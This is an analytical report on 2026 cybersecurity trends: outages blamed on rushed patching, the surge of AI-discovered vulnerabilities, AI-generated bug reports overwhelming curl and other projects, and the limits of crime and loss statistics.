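Between 12 and 17 November, several large American organisations had serious outages. Microsoft's email and office services failed on the 12th. On the 13th, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) halted takeoffs nationwide for about five hours, which delayed more than 10,000 flights. In the following days, customers of JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America and Wells Fargo had trouble using their accounts, and Apple's payment and storage services and an internal network at the National Security Agency (NSA) went down.

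None of the organisations called its outage an attack. Most blamed system upgrades that had gone wrong, according to Stanciuc's *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (2026). An upgrade is not necessarily a security patch, and the two outages explained in most detail do not seem to have started with a security patch.

Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) traces the email failure to a hidden defect in the version of Windows that its mail gateways used. Planned maintenance had left fewer servers working, traffic from Teams, Microsoft's chat and meeting service, had moved to the same gateways, and North American use was at its daily peak. Microsoft says its systems could normally have handled all three at once, but the defect made overloaded servers stop responding. Endicott (2026), in *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm*, adds that the defect had gone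 unnoticed for months and that a system meant to contain such failures did not work. Microsoft does not list a rushed patch among the causes, though planned maintenance can include installing patches.

The FAA blamed an equipment problem. Berger and Rose (2026), in *FAA blames Friday's ground stop on 'equipment issue' during telecoms network upgrade*, report that the contractor L3Harris had been updating old equipment at a remote site. CBS News' *FAA lifts nationwide ground stop that disrupted thousands of flights* (2026) cites unnamed sources who said that a network update had caused a reboot and then a crash. In a statement published in Halldale's *FAA Statement on Nationwide Ground Stop* (2026), the FAA attributes the stoppage to a flood of data from two sites. These accounts are compatible and describe replacing ageing equipment more than making an emergency repair. Konkel (2026), in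 *Legacy tech issue led to FAA's nationwide ground stop*, reports that officials saw no connection with Microsoft's outage.

The evidence for hurried patching is stronger for the banks and the NSA, but second-hand. A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner's team told Forlini that botched patches were linked to both. Stanciuc cites a newspaper report in which three people familiar with private talks said bank executives and the NSA had told members of Congress the same thing. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said more generally that companies' patching was causing short-term disruption.

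Several security executives agreed. Yuval Itzchakov, the technology chief of a security company, told Reuters that emergency patches now go into core systems within hours, often without full testing. Nikesh Arora, head of Palo Alto Networks, blamed some of the outages on a deluge of patches. Their explanation is plausible, but they sell security products and were describing a general problem, not findings from a particular bank. Another adviser, John Cosgrove, also blamed the banks' short-term cost cutting, which had left their systems less able to cope with rapid change.

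Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, told Congress there was no sign the outages were related. Patching could still be a common factor, because if every bank is installing far more patches than usual, several could have separate failures in the same week.

A simple calculation shows how this could happen. If each patch has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a serious outage, a company that installs 100 a month has a 1% chance of an outage that month. With 1,415 patches, the chance is 13%. If rushed testing doubles the risk of each patch, the chance rises to 25%. The true figures are unknown, and Microsoft combines many fixes into one update, so the risks are not independent. But more patches and less testing should both increase outages.

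If hurried patches did cause the banks' outages, the race between attackers and defenders harmed the banks' customers without anyone attacking the banks. A count of break-ins would miss this harm to bystanders. The patches may still have been worth the disruption. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance compared patching to closing a bridge to repair a crack, which is disruptive but better than letting the bridge collapse. The comparison works for flaws that attackers would have used. Attackers never use the large majority of flaws, and patching those gains very little, though nobody can be sure in advance which ones they are.

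### Will the surge end?

Talos expects the number of new flaws to level off and then fall. Dontje argues that most of the surge comes from old code, which is in limited supply. Talos compares the surge to format-string flaws, which come from a particular mistake in how a program prints text. After researchers recognised the mistake around 2000, they found it in many existing programs. They later found fewer cases because programmers had repaired the old ones and new tools warned them before they repeated the mistake.

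The opposite forecast is that new code will bring new flaws. KnowBe4's *100,000+ New Vulnerabilities This Year and Most Will Be Zero-Days Exploited Faster* predicts that AI will remove the common mistakes but make software more complex, which will lead to flaws that are harder to find. It also expects AI to copy the same mistakes into many programs. The evidence so far does not support the title's claim that most flaws will be zero-days. The point about complexity is more persuasive, and Mozilla conceded something similar about AI-written code.

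Both forecasts could be partly right. Suppose existing software contains 85,000 flaws that current AI can find, and searchers find a fifth of the remaining flaws each month. They find 17,000 in the first month, about as many as became public in November. If programmers add 3,000 new flaws a month, monthly discoveries fall to about 4,000 after a year and settle at 3,000. If AI-written code raises the number of new flaws to 6,000 a month, discoveries fall to about 6,800 after a year and settle at 6,000. The surge ends in both cases, but in the second, discoveries stay well above the 2025 level of about 4,000 a month.

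The format-string comparison fits less well if AI keeps improving. A format-string flaw is one recognisable mistake, so defenders can finish searching for it. But a stronger AI model can find flaws that the last one missed, as Claude Mythos Preview did in Firefox. Each new AI model could therefore start another surge of discoveries in code that had seemed clean. Defenders might never use up the supply of flaws, whereas they do in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model.

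Some recent evidence points to a peak. Hendrix and Faler report that Linus Torvalds, who created the Linux operating system, saw signs of one in early November. Microsoft fixed fewer flaws in November than in October. The number of new CVEs grew by 22% in September and 14% in October, but by only 1% in November.

The slowdown is less clear on closer inspection. November had one fewer working day than October, and new CVEs per working day rose by 6%. In the first few days of December, new CVEs appeared at about November's rate. The number of CVEs scored high or critical fell from 8,492 in October to 7,995 in November, but the number not yet scored rose by more than that, and some of those will probably prove serious.

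A flat total could also mean that the people who confirm and publish flaws cannot work any faster. In that case, the number published would stay high for months even if nobody found anything new, because there would still be a backlog of findings like Anthropic's. One month's figures are not enough to tell whether the supply of flaws is shrinking or reviewers are working at capacity.

Earlier forecasts have been too low. In June, FIRST, an international association of security teams, expected 66,000 CVEs in 2026, and the total passed that in September. Late that month, the US cybersecurity agency cited a forecast of 96,000, which the total passed in November. Google's analysts expect AI-assisted discovery and exploitation to keep growing in the short to medium term. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy head of information security, is more pessimistic and warned in November that a much larger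 wave was coming within months.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) finds that AI is changing which kinds of flaw people discover as well as how many. This makes it risky to forecast from a single type of flaw. A peak in 2027 seems plausible if models improve slowly, but there could be several if they improve quickly.

Even if the supply of new flaws runs out, attackers will still have the old ones. About a third of the KEV entries that Rosendahl examined came from 2025 or earlier, so many organisations had failed to install patches even when there were far fewer of them. Suppose a hospital's software is affected by 2,000 of the 100,000 flaws that become public in a year, and its staff can install 100 patches a month. If the surge stopped at the end of that year, the hospital would still have 800 flaws to patch, which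 would take another eight months, and attackers could already have studied the patch for every one.

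## AI-written reports and the limits of human checking

Someone has to check whether a reported flaw is real before anyone can patch it. Large companies pay people to do this, but many open-source projects rely on volunteers. AI has made reports much easier to write, and in 2026 several projects could not check them as fast as they arrived.

Some organisations pay a reward, called a bounty, for each real flaw reported to them. People may send reports to help, to earn the bounty or for other reasons. Bugcrowd, a company that runs bounty programmes, traced many bad reports to two groups. One was newcomers whose AI agents submitted findings that nobody had checked. The other was security firms that seemed to be sending thin reports from fake accounts to train their own AI on Bugcrowd's verdicts. An attacker could also flood a team with false reports to delay a repair. Teams receive all these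 reports in the same inbox, mostly from strangers.

### When reports arrive faster than people can check them

Suppose a team can check 10 reports a day. If 8 arrive each day, it keeps up. If 12 arrive, two are left over every day, so after 30 days 60 reports are waiting and a new one waits six days to be checked. The backlog grows at the same rate regardless of how many reports are true.

Delays start before the team reaches its limit, because reports tend to arrive in bunches. In the simplest queueing model, where arrivals and checking times are random, the average number of days from arrival to verdict is one divided by the spare capacity in reports per day. For a team that can check 10 reports a day, that is half a day when 8 arrive daily, one day when 9 do and two days when 9.5 do.

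Better reports can make the backlog worse, because a detailed account of a subtle flaw takes longer to assess than an obvious fake. If the average report takes 50% longer to check, the team can check fewer than seven a day and falls behind even when only eight arrive.

Finding a real flaw takes more checking when a smaller share of reports are true. If a report takes h hours to check and a share p of reports are true, finding one real flaw takes h/p hours on average. At two hours per report, that is 4 hours if half the reports are true and 40 hours if one in 20 is.

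In *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), Daniel Stenberg, founder of the open-source project curl, quotes an example from the company Contrast Security. An AI scan of a large business program cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At half an hour each, checking them all cost $128,000, about 400 times as much as the scan. Making the scan ten times cheaper would hardly change the total cost. An attacker with the same list could stop checking after finding one exploitable flaw.

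### curl's bounty and what came after

Curl transfers data over the internet, and there are around 30 billion copies of it in phones, cars, televisions and online services. Its bounty programme started in 2019 and by July 2025 had paid just over $90,000 for 81 real flaws, or about $1,100 each.

By then the programme was in trouble. *Death by a thousand slops* (Stenberg, 2025) estimated that only 5% of that year's reports had described genuine vulnerabilities (flaws an attacker could use). About 20% were "AI slop", plausible text about flaws that did not exist. Three or four of the security team's seven members worked on each report, and each spent between half an hour and three hours on it, though some had perhaps three hours a week for curl.

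The curl project tried to discourage bad reports. According to LWN, a news site for Linux developers, it asked people to declare whether they had used AI, but they stopped admitting it after three or four reports. People it banned could open new accounts. Public shaming helped, but not enough. On 1 February 2026 curl ended its bounty and left HackerOne, the platform that handled its reports. It returned to HackerOne in March but no longer paid rewards, according to Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026).

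The fakes then almost disappeared. In April, Stenberg (2026), in *High-Quality Chaos*, put the share of confirmed vulnerabilities at 15–16%, about the same as in 2024. The last column of this table assumes that each report takes 3.5 hours of people's time in total:

| | Reports | Confirmed as vulnerabilities | Checking per confirmed vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | About 2 a week | 5% | 70 hours |
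| Spring 2026 | About twice the 2025 rate | 15–16% | 23 hours |
| One AI scan, November 2026 | 45 in one email | 11% | 32 hours |

The blog post *AI bug bounty in 2026* credits the improvement to the end of the bounty. Stenberg, who posts as bagder, disagrees: "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". Maintainers of 27 other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told him they were seeing the same trend, which supports his explanation. But curl had just stopped paying bounties, which may also have discouraged some opportunists.

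The team remained under pressure even as the reports improved. By late May, more than one report was arriving each day, and in *The pressure*, Stenberg (2026) described spending almost all day on them and worrying about the health of the rest of the team. At 3.5 hours per report, two reports a week take 7 hours, while one a day takes about 25 hours a week. The actual time may have been higher, because Stenberg later estimated that each issue took hours to days.

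In July curl stopped accepting reports for a month. Maintainers went back to reviewing new features, and no emergency came up. Stenberg said the break may have been the project's best decision in a long while, though it was too early to know whether attackers had benefited.

In September a researcher at Anthropic used the company's scanner to find one of curl's worst flaws in years. A malicious server could run its own code on the computer of someone uploading a file to it, though only under conditions that would be very hard to arrange. Curl's team confirmed the flaw within hours and moved the next release forward by two weeks. This is why Stenberg (2026), in *ignore the slop*, rejects the advice to ignore AI-written reports. Curl had received hundreds of reports in the preceding months, all involving AI to some extent.

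The worst overload came in October. Stenberg's *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*, a weekly newsletter, describes about 10 new reports a day over a weekend and the days that followed. At 3.5 hours each, they would take about 35 hours of work a day.

The team responded by making most reports public. Since 26 October, researchers have had to post flaws of low or medium severity openly, so that anyone can help assess and fix them. More than 90% of past reports were below high severity. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026), Stenberg concedes that attackers will have slightly longer to use these flaws before users get a fix, so the overload also puts curl's users at slightly more risk.

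In November, Anthropic's scanner sent the curl project 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that the maintainers confirmed five, all of low severity. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs, and one had the problem backwards, so its suggested patch would have created the flaw it described. So 41 of the 45 reports identified something worth fixing, but only five identified something an attacker could use. Two weeks later, 11 of the bugs were still unresolved.

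By mid-November, curl had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, as many as the bounty had produced in its first six years. Most of the recent findings are minor, and some depend on combinations of settings that nobody is likely to use. If curl refuses to issue a CVE for one, the reporter can appeal. In one such dispute, the organisation handling the appeal asked curl for its reasoning three times over four months before agreeing with it. When a CVE is published, security teams around the world also have to update their copies of curl.

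### Google and the bounty platforms

Google has far more staff than curl, but in October 2026 it too suspended part of a bug bounty, and stopped accepting reports of product flaws in its open-source software. Markovic (2026), in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*, attributes this to a surge of invalid AI-generated reports. Google had already complained in March about invented bugs and trivial findings, according to Keverenge (2026) in *Google praised AI for finding bugs*.

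Google was still getting fake reports six months after they had practically vanished at curl, possibly because Google's programme paid for reports and curl's no longer did. If so, ending the bounty helped curl more than Stenberg believes. But the comparison is weak because the two programmes cover different software.

Bounty platforms differ as well. Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports* says that Bugcrowd's submissions more than quadrupled during three weeks in March, and that most were false or of low quality. HackerOne's submissions rose 76% in the year to March 2026, while the share that described real vulnerabilities held at 25%. Its customers therefore learned of 76% more flaws, though their checking work grew by the same proportion. If 100 reports became 176, the number of real flaws rose from 25 to 44 and the number of false reports from 75 to 132. *AI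 bug bounty in 2026* is therefore mistaken in concluding from HackerOne's figures that the increase was almost entirely noise.

*Copilot or Culprit?* (2026), a larger study, examined 120,918 bug reports from 101 open-source projects. It looked at reproducers, which are scripts or files that trigger a reported bug so that a maintainer can see it. Maintainers rejected 23.5% of AI-generated reproducers and 5.1% of others. Most AI-generated reproducers were acceptable, but a maintainer still has to run each one to find out.

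### Exploit code that contains no exploit

After a flaw becomes public, people post proofs of concept, programs that demonstrate how to exploit it. Security companies collect these to learn which flaws attackers could easily use. *Death By 20,000 PoCs* (Peterson, 2026) describes how VulnCheck checks them by hand. Its team reviewed roughly 20,000 exploits and analyses in 2025 and more than 17,800 in 2026 by mid-August, a pace about 40% higher.

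Up to a fifth of the exploit code that VulnCheck tracks comes from GitHub, a site where anyone can publish code. VulnCheck's team used to accept about 51% of the GitHub repositories it reviewed, but in 2026 it has accepted 45%. It now reviews about 2.2 repositories for each usable exploit, up from just under 2.

The most common reason for rejecting a repository was that it contained no exploit code. Some of these repositories were empty placeholders, some only checked whether a system had the flaw, and many were AI-written summaries with emojis. The next most common reason was AI-generated code that looked like an exploit but did not work. A few repositories asked for payment, and others contained malicious code.

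VulnCheck's experts can recognise fakes, and few GitHub users seem to fall for them. Peterson is more worried about commercial security products that treat any such repository as a sign of danger without checking it. A company that relies on one of these products could rush to patch a flaw that nobody can yet exploit before a more dangerous one.

### Has the flood of patches peaked?

In May 2026 Linus Torvalds complained that AI bug reports had made the Linux kernel's security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable" (GamingOnLinux, 2026). The main problem was duplicate reports from different people who had found the same bugs with the same tools. Each duplicate wastes a maintainer's time, but it is also evidence that attackers with those tools could find the bug.

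Torvalds was still optimistic about the long run. Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds on How AI is Impacting the Hunt* quotes a description of AI-found bugs as "short-term pain", since every repair improves the software. Torvalds also said that small teams could burn out, especially when people submit reports and never answer questions about them.

The signs of a peak that Torvalds saw in November came from only one part of the kernel, according to remarks quoted in Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds Wonders If Linux's AI-Prompted Patch Flood Has Peaked* (2026). The lead developer of BPF, which runs small programs in isolation, had said that fixes were now coming in faster than new reports. Torvalds said this "sounds lovely if true", but that most other areas had not reached that point. He said only that the trend might be starting to reverse.

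The BPF claim could be right even if as many reports are arriving as before. If 12 reports arrive each day and developers fix 13, the backlog shrinks. A smaller project may be unable to fix reports that quickly. Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress* points out that Linux has plenty of developers, while most open-source projects have few resources.

Other signs from the kernel point the other way. Developers had just submitted 19,671 changes for Linux 7.4, the most ever for one version, according to Slashdot's *AI Makes Linux 7.4 Merge Window the Largest in Kernel History* (2026). AI may not be the only cause, since developers expect this version to get long-term support, which gives them a reason to get their changes in (Rudra, *Linux 7.4's Merge Window is Huge*, 2026). But in the same week as Torvalds's remarks, Lorenzo Stoakes, a developer who maintains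 parts of the kernel, stopped reviewing most code outside those parts. AI-generated changes had grown to half of what Stoakes saw in review.

### Can AI do the checking?

AI may be able to check reports as well as write them, and it already does part of the work. AI-written reports to curl now often include a good reproducer, which used to be one of the hardest parts of a report to write. *Copilot or Culprit?* finds that maintainers increasingly use AI to investigate code and suggest fixes. In 2025, HackerOne launched a service in which AI agents flag duplicates and pick out likely threats for human reviewers.

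AI can also rank reports by how serious they are. In *Learning to Triage Vulnerability Reports from Program Analysis* (2025), models trained on 1,883 JavaScript packages learned to put the more serious warnings from an automatic scanner first. A team that receives 12 reports a day and can check 10 will still leave two unchecked, but with a good ranking those will usually be the least important.

Judging how much a flaw matters is harder. *Narratives Mislead* (2026) had eight language models score the severity of 240 flaws from a bounty platform, where the software makers and the finders had already agreed on scores. The wording of the reports misled the models. People who want a bounty have an incentive to write that a flaw "could lead to" something terrible. Some software makers also won't send details of an unrepaired flaw to an outside AI service, so they can use only smaller models that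 they run themselves.

A model may also lack the background needed to check a report. Nitu's *AI Scales Bug Bounty Reports. Product Knowledge Scales Triage* describes how the software company Splunk checks its bounty reports. A general-purpose model could summarise a report but could not judge it reliably until Splunk gave it the product's design, its known bugs and rules about evidence. People at Splunk still make the final decision.

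Suppose 30 of 200 reports are real, and an AI filter passes on 90% of the real ones and 20% of the rest. People then have 61 reports to check, 27 of them real. At 3.5 hours per report, the checking time per real flaw found falls from 23 hours to 8. But the filter also rejects three real reports, and if the number of reports more than triples, people have as much work as before. The number of reports curl received rose by about that much between July 2025 and May 2026.

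Mozilla did not use AI to filter Firefox bug reports in 2025, because it feared losing real ones, according to *AI slop and fake reports are exhausting some security bug bounties*. Models have since improved a great deal, but they still miss flaws. In August 2026, Stenberg wrote that Claude Mythos and OpenAI's Codex Security could find nothing more in curl. Within days, a system from the security company Aisle had produced 29 reports and found six flaws that became CVEs, according to *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (Fort, 2026). Fort works for Aisle, but curl's records support the claim that the company's tools find real flaws.

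Repairs also need human approval. Linux requires a person to inspect, test and sign off on every change made with AI, and Hyrax points out that the number of maintainers has not grown. If a program had automatically accepted the patch suggested in curl's backwards report, it would have put a new vulnerability into billions of devices. A second AI model might have caught the mistake, but it could also have accepted the same confident explanation.

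People can also check findings before sending them. Aisle's engineers did this for about a year, and their work led to 35 curl CVEs, more than any other group or person has found. They also wrote dozens of changes to curl's code. In *A curl audit by Aisle* (2026), Stenberg has nothing but praise for them. This approach still takes many hours of skilled work, but the company that runs the scan does that work instead of the volunteers who receive the results.

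## What incident counts and losses show

Bug reports and patches cost defenders time even when no attack succeeds. To find out whether more attacks are succeeding, we have to rely on organisations that count different things:

| Source | What it counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints to the police | People who say an online crime harmed them | Many victims never complain |
| Breach studies | Break-ins that somebody noticed and investigated | The mix of contributors can change from year to year |
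| Leak sites | Victims that extortion gangs name in public | Gangs can leave out victims who pay |
| Insurance claims | Losses that policyholders ask an insurer to cover | Uninsured victims do not appear |
| Surveys | What people or companies say happened to them | A few wrong answers can dominate the total |

Reported losses from online fraud have risen steeply, while the evidence on break-ins is mixed. It is much harder to tell how much AI contributed to either.

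### A million complaints to the FBI

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) collects reports from the public. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) gives totals for 2025 and several earlier years, and the 2024 complaint count comes from HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*:

| | 2020 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints | 791,790 | 859,532 | 1,008,597 |
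| Reported losses | $4.2bn | $16.6bn | $20.9bn |
| Loss per complaint | $5,300 | $19,300 | $20,700 |

Losses grew fivefold in five years, but complaints grew by only 27%. If AI had mainly helped criminals reach more people, we would expect complaints to have grown more than the loss per complaint, but the loss per complaint grew more. AI could still have contributed to the losses by helping scammers keep each victim paying for longer.

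The timing also counts against AI as the main cause. Losses reached $10.3 billion in 2022, and ChatGPT came out only in November of that year. Losses grew by about 57% a year from 2020 to 2022 and by 27% a year from 2022 to 2025. Language models cannot explain the earlier growth, and whatever caused it may still be raising losses.

Most of the money went to people who talked their victims into paying. The last row of this table adds up the five categories that the FBI calls cyber threats, which are ransomware, data breaches, malicious software, botnets and SIM swaps (taking over someone's phone number):

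| Reported losses | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $4.57bn | $6.57bn | $8.65bn |
| Business email compromise | $2.95bn | $2.77bn | $3.05bn |
| Fake technical or customer support | $0.92bn | $1.46bn | $2.13bn |
| Cyber threats | $0.67bn | $0.41bn | $0.52bn |

Reported losses from cyber threats were lower in 2025 than in 2023, although complaints rose from about 8,800 to 10,200. The reported losses are certainly too low. The FBI's ransomware figure, $32 million in 2025, leaves out lost business, wages and repairs, and some companies report an attack without giving any loss. The cyber threat figures also exclude personal data breaches, which accounted for another $1.3 billion in 2025, but that category mixes intrusions with accidental leaks.

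Phishing complaints fell from 298,878 in 2023 to 191,561 in 2025, while the losses reported in them rose from $19 million to $216 million. Each successful message may now cost its victim more, but people may also have stopped reporting messages that cost them nothing.

### Complaints that mention AI

In 2025 the FBI counted AI-related complaints as a separate category for the first time. It received 22,364 of them, with losses of $893 million. These made up 2% of all complaints and 4% of all losses. Investment fraud accounted for $632 million of the AI-related losses.

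The figure could greatly understate how often criminals use AI. A victim usually can't tell whether a model wrote the messages that persuaded them, and a scammer has no reason to say so. The FBI points out that scammers can use AI to hold thousands of conversations that all look different. It also argues that many victims must be unaware of AI's role, because investment fraud cost more than $8 billion and complaints that mention AI cover only a small part of that. This argument is weak, since the same gap would exist if most of the scammers had not used AI.

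A complaint enters the category if it contains any reference to AI. Someone who put money into a fake fund that promised to trade with AI would qualify, even if a person wrote every message. Scammers who do use AI might also have stolen the same money without it. Suppose they used AI in scams that cost victims $4 billion, but would have stolen 90% of that anyway. AI would then have caused $400 million in losses, less than half the FBI's figure of $893 million. SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) calls that figure a floor. It may well be one for losses in which AI played some part, but the losses AI caused could be lower.

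Investment fraud complaints that mention AI involved an average loss of about $145,000, compared with $119,000 for all investment fraud. AI may make these scams more effective, or scammers may use it mainly on rich targets. The FBI has no AI figures for earlier years, so its data can't yet show a trend.

### Breaches and ransomware

The latest annual study of data breaches by the telecoms company Verizon covers more than 22,000 breaches between November 2024 and October 2025, according to Positive Technologies' *Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026). Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) found ransomware in 48% of them, up from 44% a year earlier. This does not show that ransomware attacks increased. If there were 44 ransomware breaches in both years and other breaches fell from 56 to 48, the share would also rise from 44% to about 48%.

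Attackers got in by exploiting a software flaw in 31% of the breaches Verizon studied. In a press release, Verizon (2026) says this was the first time in the study's 19 years that flaws had overtaken stolen passwords as the most common way in. It also says the data predate the latest AI models, so the study doesn't cover the 2026 surge in AI-found flaws.

Ransomware seems to have become less profitable per attack. The security company SOCRadar (2026), summarising Verizon's study, reports that the share of victims who refused to pay rose from 65% to 69%, while the median payment fell from $150,000 to $139,875. If every payment had equalled the median, the average attack would have brought in $52,500 the year before and $43,400 in the latest year. A gang would then need 21% more attacks to earn the same amount. Gangs could therefore attack more often when victims refuse more or pay less.

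In surveys by the security company Sophos (2026) of organisations hit by ransomware, the median ransom demand fell from $2 million to $1.3 million and then to $698,000 in the latest report. But attackers encrypted data in 56% of attacks, up from 50% a year earlier, and the average cost of recovery rose 11% to $1.7 million. Measured by encryption rates and recovery costs, the balance per attack shifted towards the attackers, although lower demands and payments favoured the victims.

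Verizon found that 31% of all victims paid a ransom, while Sophos found that 48% of organisations whose data attackers had encrypted did. Most of the difference comes from counting different victims. If attackers encrypt data in 56% of attacks and 48% of those victims pay, about 27% of all victims pay.

Counts from leak sites, where gangs name their victims to pressure them, continue into 2026. The security company Rapid7 counted 1,112 American victims in the third quarter (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). In the ten countries with the most ransomware incidents in government, such incidents rose from 48 in the second quarter to 55 in the third, which is too small a rise to mean much. Leak site counts can also grow because more victims refuse to pay. For example, if gangs attack 1,000 companies a year and name every one that doesn't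 pay, a rise in the share refusing from 65% to 69% would add 40 victims to the sites without any increase in attacks.

### Three days from disclosure to attack

Rapid7's third-quarter report found that attackers took an average of three days to exploit a high-severity flaw after it became public, and that 71% of the exploitation it tracked began within a week. Rapid7 counted 43 newly exploited flaws with a high or critical severity score. Attackers could exploit 34 of these without a password or a mistake by a user.

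Like Recorded Future's 24-hour average, these figures leave out flaws that attackers never exploited. Faster attacks also don't necessarily mean more attacks. If criminals break into the same 100 companies in three days instead of thirty, the number of break-ins stays the same, but patching in the second week no longer protects a company. Speed increases the number of break-ins only if attackers use the time they save on more targets, or if defenders can't patch any faster.

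AI played an operational part in the attacks described in 8% of the threat reports that Rapid7 tracked. In the documented cases, people still chose the targets and goals, while AI helped with tactics and execution. One report can cover a single break-in or a campaign against hundreds of companies, so 8% of reports is not necessarily 8% of incidents, which is how Townsend (2026) describes the figure in *High-Severity Flaws Exploited in Three Days as Ransomware Dominates Q3*. Analysts are also more likely to write reports about unusual attacks, and they often can't tell whether an attacker used AI.

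Christiaan Beek, who leads Rapid7's intelligence work, says AI has caused an explosion in the discovery of flaws but not in their exploitation. His claim fits the KEV list, which grew far more slowly than the CVE catalogue in 2026, though exploitation still grew.

### More internet, more reports

Crime counts can rise because there is more to steal online. Jardine (2015), in *Global Cyberspace Is Safer than You Think*, compares a town of 1,000 people and 100 violent crimes a year with a city of 100,000 people and 1,000 violent crimes. The city has ten times as many crimes, but each resident's risk is a tenth as high. Jardine argues that we should likewise divide cybercrime by the size of the internet.

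Jardine divided security figures for 2008 to 2014 by measures of the internet's size, such as users, websites and data traffic. In more than 30 comparisons, the trend always looked better after the division. For example, the number of new software flaws and the cost of responding to a breach had risen in total but fallen relative to the internet's size.

Dividing by a growing number always makes a trend look better, so the improvement in every case is unsurprising. Only the cases in which a rise turned into a fall are informative, and they depend on a sensible measure of the internet's size. Data traffic, for example, grows when people watch more video, which hardly exposes them to more crime. Jardine also cautions that much of the data on the internet is proprietary and gives only a partial view.

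Dividing the FBI's figures by the number of internet users would not change the trend much, because most Americans were already online in 2020. Reported losses grew fivefold, while the amount of money people handle online probably grew a good deal but less than that, so losses probably rose relative to the money handled online.

The total still matters even when a rate uses the right denominator. A city with 1,000 victims has to provide hospital beds for all of them, whatever its rate. In Australia, total card fraud grew by almost half while the fraud rate ended up about where it started.

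Rates can mislead too. *Sometimes Three Rights Really Do Make a Wrong* (Jardine, 2017) shows that online security can seem to get worse when the underlying trends are improving. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within every group reverses when we combine the groups. Suppose 900 of 1,000 internet users are experienced and 2% of them fall for a scam each year, while 10% of the 100 newcomers do, which makes 28 victims. Later there are 500 of each, and the rates have fallen to 1.6% and 8%. Both groups are safer, but there are now 48 victims per 1,000 users.

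Crime has also moved online. Anderson, Barton and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Changing Cost of Cybercrime*, concluded that about half of all property crime was online by then. If a thief switches from burglary to online fraud, the cybercrime figures rise even though total crime does not.

Changes in reporting could explain much of the recent rise in complaints, though less of the rise in losses. Complaints to the FBI rose by 17% in 2025. That would have happened without any more crime if the share of victims who complained had risen from 10% to 11.7%. Two details in the FBI's tables suggest that reporting did change. Complaints about threats of violence more than tripled in 2025, and it is hard to see how AI would have caused that. Phishing complaints from people over 60 rose from 2,856 to 48,064 in two years, while total phishing complaints fell by a third. A change that large probably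 has more to do with how people file complaints or how the FBI records them than with any shift by scammers toward older people.

Better detection can also raise counts of break-ins. If companies notice 50 of 100 intrusions one year and 75 of 100 the next, recorded intrusions rise by half even though the actual number hasn't changed. The problem gets worse when attackers and defenders both adopt AI, because defenders' tools may find intrusions that would once have gone unnoticed. AI could then increase both the number of attacks and the share that is recorded, and researchers couldn't tell from the records alone how much each contributed to the rise.

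Cryptocurrency is the fourth complication, because it lets victims send large sums abroad quickly and the payments are hard to reverse. Complaints that mention it account for $11.4 billion, or 54% of the losses reported to the FBI in 2025. Investment fraud makes up the largest part of that sum, and the FBI attributes it mainly to criminal organisations in Southeast Asia that force trafficked people to run the scams. Forced labour also makes scam messages cheap to produce, even without AI.

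Losses involving cryptocurrency rose by 22% in 2025, while all other losses rose by about 30%, so cryptocurrency does not explain the whole increase.

### Why surveys of losses mislead

Surveys could include victims who never complain. But Florêncio and Herley (2016) argue in *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* that most survey estimates of cybercrime losses are worthless, because a handful of respondents determine the result.

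One or two answers can greatly change a survey's estimate of national losses. If researchers ask 1,000 people about their losses and scale the answers up to a population of 200 million, each answer stands for 200,000 people. One person who claims to have lost $50,000 then adds $10 billion to the estimate. In an American survey of identity theft in 2006, the researchers threw out two answers from a sample of about 5,000. Keeping them would have added $37.3 billion and tripled the estimate.

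Such errors don't cancel out, because a reported loss can't be less than zero. A person who lost nothing can claim to have lost $50,000, which raises the average, but understatements can lower it only a little.

The problem is worse because victims are rare. If 2% of people are victims, a survey of 1,000 people will include only about 20. If losses are as unequal as wealth in the United States, one of those 20 will account for about half of the estimate. Victims may also be more likely to respond than everyone else. If they are five times as likely, their share of the sample will be about five times too high. And if 1% of people are victims and another 1% invent incidents, half of the reported cases will be false.

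Loss estimates can change greatly from one survey to the next. The US Federal Trade Commission's estimate of what identity theft cost fell from $47 billion in 2004 to $15.6 billion in 2006, then jumped to $54 billion in 2008. If AI had arrived in 2007, the more than threefold rise between the last two surveys could have been wrongly attributed to it.

The FBI avoids the multiplication problem because it adds up complaints without scaling them to the population. Its total still depends on what people claim and on a small number of very large losses. In 2025, 18,589 people whose complaints mentioned cryptocurrency each reported losing more than $100,000. They made up less than 2% of complaints but accounted for more than $1.85 billion in losses. Florêncio and Herley's criticism also applies to averages from company surveys. The average cost of a data breach in IBM's latest study is $6 million,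 according to ASIS International's *Average Cost Of A Data Breach Hits Six Million Dollars* (2026). A few enormous breaches can move such an average, and it doesn't show how many breaches there were.

Insurance claims are more promising because an insurer knows how many policies it has sold, so it can calculate both the frequency of claims and their severity, meaning the average cost of a claim. If 2% of policyholders claim in a year and the average claim is $100,000, the expected loss is $2,000 per policy. If AI made small companies worth attacking, frequency should rise and severity should fall. If it mainly made attacks on large companies more damaging, severity should rise.

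Insurers' figures have their own bias, because an insurer can lower its claim frequency by refusing to cover companies with weak defences. They are also less useful for comparisons over long periods. Florêncio and Herley quote an executive at the insurer Chubb who said in 2010 that the industry had "no expected loss data and no financial impact data".

### What defence costs compared with what thieves take

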